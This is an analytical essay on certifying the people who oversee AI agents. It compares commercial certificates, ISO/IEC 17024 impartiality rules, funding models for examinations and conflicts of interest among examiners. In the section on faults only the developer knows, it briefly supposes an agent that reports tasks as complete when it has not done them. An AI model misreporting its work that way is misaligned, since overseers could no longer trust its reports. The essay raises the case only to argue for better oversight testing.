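Certiprof, which issues professional certificates online, sells one for managers of AI agents. Its *AI Agent Manager Professional Certification (AIAM™)* describes a 60-minute online examination of 40 multiple-choice questions, taken under remote supervision. Candidates need no course, work experience or technical background. One attempt costs $200, and the certificate lasts a year. At launch, Certiprof charged $250, or $150 in Latin America, for a package that included study material and a practice examination.

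Certiprof gives the pass mark as 80 per cent and, in the same line, as 28 correct answers out of 40, which is 70 per cent. Someone who can answer 70 per cent of such questions on average would pass about 58 times in 100 if the pass mark is 28, but only about 11 times in 100 if it is 32, which is 80 per cent. According to a notice on the product page, AI generated the description and someone reviewed it for accuracy. If the notice also covers the examination details, this is a small example of a reviewer missing an AI system's mistake.

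Multiple-choice questions can test whether someone knows when an agent should hand a customer over to a person. But a candidate reading the question already knows there is a decision to make, while a Taobao supervisor has to notice that in the middle of three other conversations. Certiprof bases the certificate on research by Srinivasan and Wei in *Harvard Business Review* and mentions no job analysis like the one behind the reactor operators' examination.

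Certiprof runs the examination, and the candidate or the employer pays for it. Each retake requires another fee, which gives Certiprof some reason to fail people. However, only people who pass can renew, and a reputation for failing candidates would put off new ones, so Certiprof probably gains more from passing candidates.

CompTIA, a large American issuer of IT certificates, offers something closer to simulator training. Its four-to-five-hour course, *AI Agent Essentials*, teaches people with little or no technical background to limit an agent's access to tools, insert human review at critical stages and diagnose problems in the agent's output. Learners also design and test simulated agents in CompTIA's Agent Simulator, which uses no real tools or data and gives AI-generated feedback on their design decisions.

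This simulator trains designers more than overseers. A learner decides where a person should check the agent's work, which is useful for a manager, but does not practise checking it while other customers wait. CompTIA could perhaps have learners watch an agent someone else has designed instead, with faults they don't know about. Learners who pass an assessment at the end of the course receive a "competency certificate", but CompTIA describes a related course with the same kind of assessment as "a training course, not a full certification exam".

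AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have certificate programmes as well. The chip maker NVIDIA lists a two-hour examination of 60 to 70 questions, also for $200, for people who design, build, deploy and govern agents. Microsoft has an examination on basic administration of its Copilot assistant and of agents. Most candidates book it through the testing company Pearson VUE. These examinations do not cover watching an agent, though someone who sets one up well may save its overseers a lot of trouble.

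Elliptic, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency transactions, offers compliance staff a certificate that teaches eight principles for governing transactions that AI agents carry out. In its announcement of the principles, published by City AM, Elliptic argued that machines now handle more transactions than any human team can review. If so, compliance staff would benefit more from learning to set limits and respond to alerts than from learning to check transactions one by one. Elliptic has a commercial reason to stress the limits of human review, because it sells software that does some of that review.

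Certiprof's and CompTIA's descriptions of these products cite no study of whether certificate holders catch more of an agent's mistakes at work. A deployer could still file such a certificate as evidence of competence under Article 26 of the AI Act. The certificate would suggest that the overseer knows the basic terms and made some effort to learn them, but it would give almost no information about how well that person oversees the deployer's own system.

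### The international standard for bodies that certify people

Accreditors judge certifying bodies against ISO/IEC 17024, a standard that applies to any occupation. The current edition, from March 2026, replaced one from 2012. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026) defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". By that definition, a test for overseers should include some actual oversight work. The standard allows written, oral, practical and observational examinations, so a certifying body could use a simulator but does not have to.

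The final draft, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), sets out the detailed rules on impartiality, and the published edition has the same headings on these points. A certifying body must keep looking for threats to its impartiality, including those from its owners, staff, finances, contracts or payments for referring candidates. It must eliminate or minimise any it finds and record how it did so. It must also decide for itself who passes. If it hired a developer to run a simulator, for example, it could not let the developer make that decision, and it would be responsible for the developer's work.

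The draft treats training and certification by the same company, or by related ones, as a threat to impartiality, but does not forbid it. In that case the certifying body must:

- document the threat on an ongoing basis and show how it eliminates or minimises it
- show that its work as a certifier is independent of the training
- avoid giving the impression that candidates gain an advantage by using both services
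- accept other training with an equivalent outcome, where it exists
- keep trainers from examining or supervising candidates they have taught, unless it can show how it controls the conflict of interest

A certifying body also may not state or imply that certification is simpler, easier or cheaper for people who take a particular course. It can be hard to tell whether a certificate complies. EC-Council's *Certified AI Program Manager (CAIPM)*, a certificate for managers of AI programmes, requires either two years' experience in information security or an official EC-Council course. Applicants can qualify without the course, so this might satisfy the rule on alternative training. But for someone without the experience, buying EC-Council's course is the easier way to qualify. The rule would bind EC-Council only if it sought accreditation for this certificate.

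The standard also distinguishes examiners, who judge whether a candidate is competent, from invigilators, who only prevent cheating. This distinction helps in judging developers' certificates. Hiring a testing company to supervise candidates makes cheating harder, but the developer may still choose the questions and set the pass mark.

A developer could even get its own certifying department accredited. Under the draft, a certifying body may be a defined part of a larger organisation, and financial or staff ties do not necessarily threaten its impartiality. The impartiality clauses do not limit how much of a body's income may come from one company. They require the body to resist commercial pressure, which is sensible but hard to check from documents. The auditors in Gujarat also worked under rules meant to keep them honest, but still reported false readings until someone repeated their measurements.

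An accreditor could do something similar by retesting a sample of the people a body has passed. The standard also allows, but does not require, "surveillance", which means periodic monitoring of a certificate holder's performance. Staging failures during live work would be a good way to do this monitoring.

Accreditors may also face some pressure to be lenient, because they usually charge the bodies they accredit. EU law generally allows each country only one national accreditor, which makes it hard for a certifying body to choose a lenient one. In the United States, a certifying body can choose among several. One of them, IAS, requires the bodies it accredits to move to the new edition of ISO/IEC 17024 within a 36-month transition period to keep their accreditation (IAS, 2026). Another, ANAB, has set a deadline of 31 March 2029, according to Melconian's *ISO/IEC 17024:2026* (2026).

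The main addition in the 2026 edition is a set of requirements for certifying bodies that use AI. Under the final draft, they must monitor the AI continually, have experts validate its results, provide human oversight and make sure their staff are competent to oversee it. A body that used a language model to mark overseers' written explanations would therefore need competent AI overseers of its own. It could test them as it tests its candidates, by inserting answers the model has marked wrongly and counting how many of those marks they correct.

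### Four ways to organise the examination

The following arrangements differ in who examines overseers and who pays.

| Arrangement | Cost | Access to knowledge of the system | Remaining route for influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator examines | High, because it needs specialist examiners and a current simulator | Poor, unless developers must disclose faults and supply each new version | Developers decide what to disclose, and examiners may want to work for them later |
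| The employer certifies | Lowest | Good on faults that occur in its own work, weaker on the model | The employer needs people on shift and so wants them to pass |
| The developer trains and an outside body examines | Medium, because many deployers can share one course and simulator | Best for the training, but the examiners may depend on the developer for it | The developer can coach candidates for the test, supply easy faults or choose a lenient body |
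| A levy on developers funds a body they do not govern | Medium to high, and developers may pass it on to customers | Poor without a duty to disclose | Developers can lobby over the levy, withhold information or offer staff |

The cost of examining each person depends heavily on how many people oversee the same system. As an invented example, suppose that keeping a simulator and its staged failures up to date for one AI agent costs €400,000 a year, and examining each candidate costs another €150. A deployer with 50 overseers would pay €8,150 for each. If 5,000 overseers at many companies shared the examination, the cost would fall to €230 each, close to what Certiprof and NVIDIA charge for multiple-choice exams. A small deployer is therefore likely to buy a general certificate or certify its staff informally unless someone organises a shared examination for the agent it uses.

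The developer is best placed to do this because it knows who its customers are and can supply each new version. The nuclear industry may move in the same direction. The NRC's February 2026 slides, *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing*, list "centralized and/or vendor-provided training programs" among the new regulatory questions it expects advanced reactors to raise. The NRC did not argue for or against such programmes, and it listed new examination standards as a separate question.

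A company that sells many copies of a small reactor could train all its customers' operators on one simulator, and an owner with a single reactor would not need a training department. But the reactor supplier's instructors who taught the Three Mile Island operators did not know the plant's exact procedures. An AI developer's instructors would similarly know little about a particular shop's refund rules or which of its staff can approve an exception. The developer could teach overseers how the agent behaves and typically fails, and the deployer could teach them its own rules and tools. The outside body would then have to examine overseers on both, using some faults that neither the developer nor the deployer had seen in advance.

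This arrangement still lets the developer choose the examiner unless a regulator assigns one or recognises only one body. A developer that can choose has much the same power over its examiner as the factories in Gujarat had over their auditors, and it can also tell customers that an easy examination shows its product is easy to oversee.

A levy removes that choice. It also avoids a common objection to public examinations, that taxpayers should not pay to make private products safe. The NRC comes close to this model, as it recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. If too many of their operators fail, these companies cannot switch to another regulator or stop paying.

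Of three ways to calculate the levy, a percentage of sales seems the least bad. A flat charge for each system would be hard on small developers and might help large ones keep them out of the market. A charge for each overseer would reward developers for claiming that their systems need fewer overseers. A percentage of sales avoids both problems, but the largest developer would then provide most of the money, and could threaten to withdraw a product or campaign for a lower rate. Setting the rate in law several years ahead would weaken that threat, because a strict examination this year would not reduce the body's income next year.

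Employer certification has the weakest protection against self-interest. That matters less for an AI agent that handles an online shop's refunds, where the employer bears the losses, than for a clinic's AI system, where patients bear them. In either case, independent retests would add little to the cost of the scheme. In the example with 5,000 overseers, the examination costs €1.15 million a year, and retesting one overseer in 20 would add €37,500, or about 3 per cent.

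### Borrowed staff and former staff

Even an independently funded body needs people who understand the systems, and many of those people work for developers. It could borrow them through secondment, in which a person works for the body temporarily but remains employed by the developer. INPO's seconded evaluators can judge other companies' plants because reactors are similar enough for an experienced operator to assess a crew elsewhere.

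AI agents may differ from one another in ways that outsiders don't know about. An engineer from a rival company would know a lot about agents in general, but might not know that a particular agent tends to invent a delivery date when the order record is blank. Someone who does know that probably works for the developer and will want a promotion there after a secondment to the certifier, which could make their judgment less independent.

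Staff seconded from the developer could suggest staged failures and explain why the agent behaves as it does, but people with no ties to the developer would choose which failures to use, set the pass mark and decide who passes. The suggested failures might still be too easy, so the certifying body could try them on experienced overseers and add some of its own.

ISO's final draft covers some of this. It counts committee members, volunteers and contractors as a certifying body's personnel, and requires them to declare any conflict of interest with a candidate. If an examiner has a conflict, the body must take and record measures to protect the examination. However, these rules concern ties to the candidate, and a seconded engineer who has never met the candidate may still want the developer's customers to pass. The body would have to handle that under its general duty to manage threats to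 impartiality, which leaves it a lot of discretion.

A stricter option is a cooling-off period, which would bar people from examining overseers of a former employer's system for a set time after they leave. But their knowledge would become outdated during that time. If a developer releases a new version every three months, someone who waits two years will have missed eight. Their friendships and loyalties may last longer than their expertise. It may therefore be better to have a short cooling-off period, or none, for giving technical advice and a longer one for deciding who passes. A rule against owning shares in the developer would remove a financial interest without any loss of knowledge, though shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

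Examiners may also favour a company they hope to join. A body could forbid them to work for any developer whose overseers they have examined until, say, a year after they leave the body. This would make recruitment harder, because good examiners have other options and AI developers pay very well. Having a second examiner blindly re-mark recorded simulator tests is probably a better safeguard, especially if that examiner does not know which company employs the candidate. The body could then compare how often each examiner passes people whom others would fail. This can catch leniency caused by money, friendship or ambition, but not a bias that all the examiners share, which is quite possible if most of them used to work for the same few developers.

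### Faults that only the developer knows about

Boeing influenced pilot training largely through what it told the FAA, and an AI developer could influence an examination for overseers in the same way. The developer may know from its own tests that an agent sometimes reports tasks as complete when it has not done them. If the certifying body does not know this, it will not include the fault in the examination, and overseers could pass without having seen it.

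A law or contract could require developers to disclose known faults before each examination is written and whenever they find a serious new one. A developer that did not could lose the right to have overseers certified for its system. But this duty is hard to enforce when nobody outside the company knows which faults it knew about. It could also discourage developers from looking for faults, since they would have to disclose only the ones they found.

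Deployers' records offer a partial check. Suppose a developer discloses 40 types of fault, and deployers' records of interventions contain 30 types, 20 of them on the developer's list. The developer has then disclosed two-thirds of the faults that deployers met. If the two lists are independent and all faults are equally easy to find, the developer's list should also contain about two-thirds of all the faults there are, so the estimated total is

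40 ÷ (20/30) = 60

The two lists together contain 50 types, which leaves about ten on neither. The real number is probably higher, because some faults are easier to find than others and the easy ones tend to appear on both lists. Deployers' records also contain only faults that somebody noticed. The method cannot show whether a developer concealed a fault or did not know about it. In either case, if the overlap fell from 20 types to 10 after an update, a certifying body could postpone the examination and test the new version itself.

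People who assess AI systems could provide another list of faults, because an independent assessor who tests an agent thoroughly will find some of those its overseers need to recognise. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with the independence of those who assess AI systems or companies, not of overseers or the bodies that certify them. If the certifying body received the assessors' findings, it would depend less on the developer for staged failures and would not need to repeat all the tests itself. Developers would have good reason to object to publishing the findings in full, because attackers could use them, so the certifying body could keep the details confidential. It could publish only how many types of fault each examination covered and how many of those the developer had disclosed.
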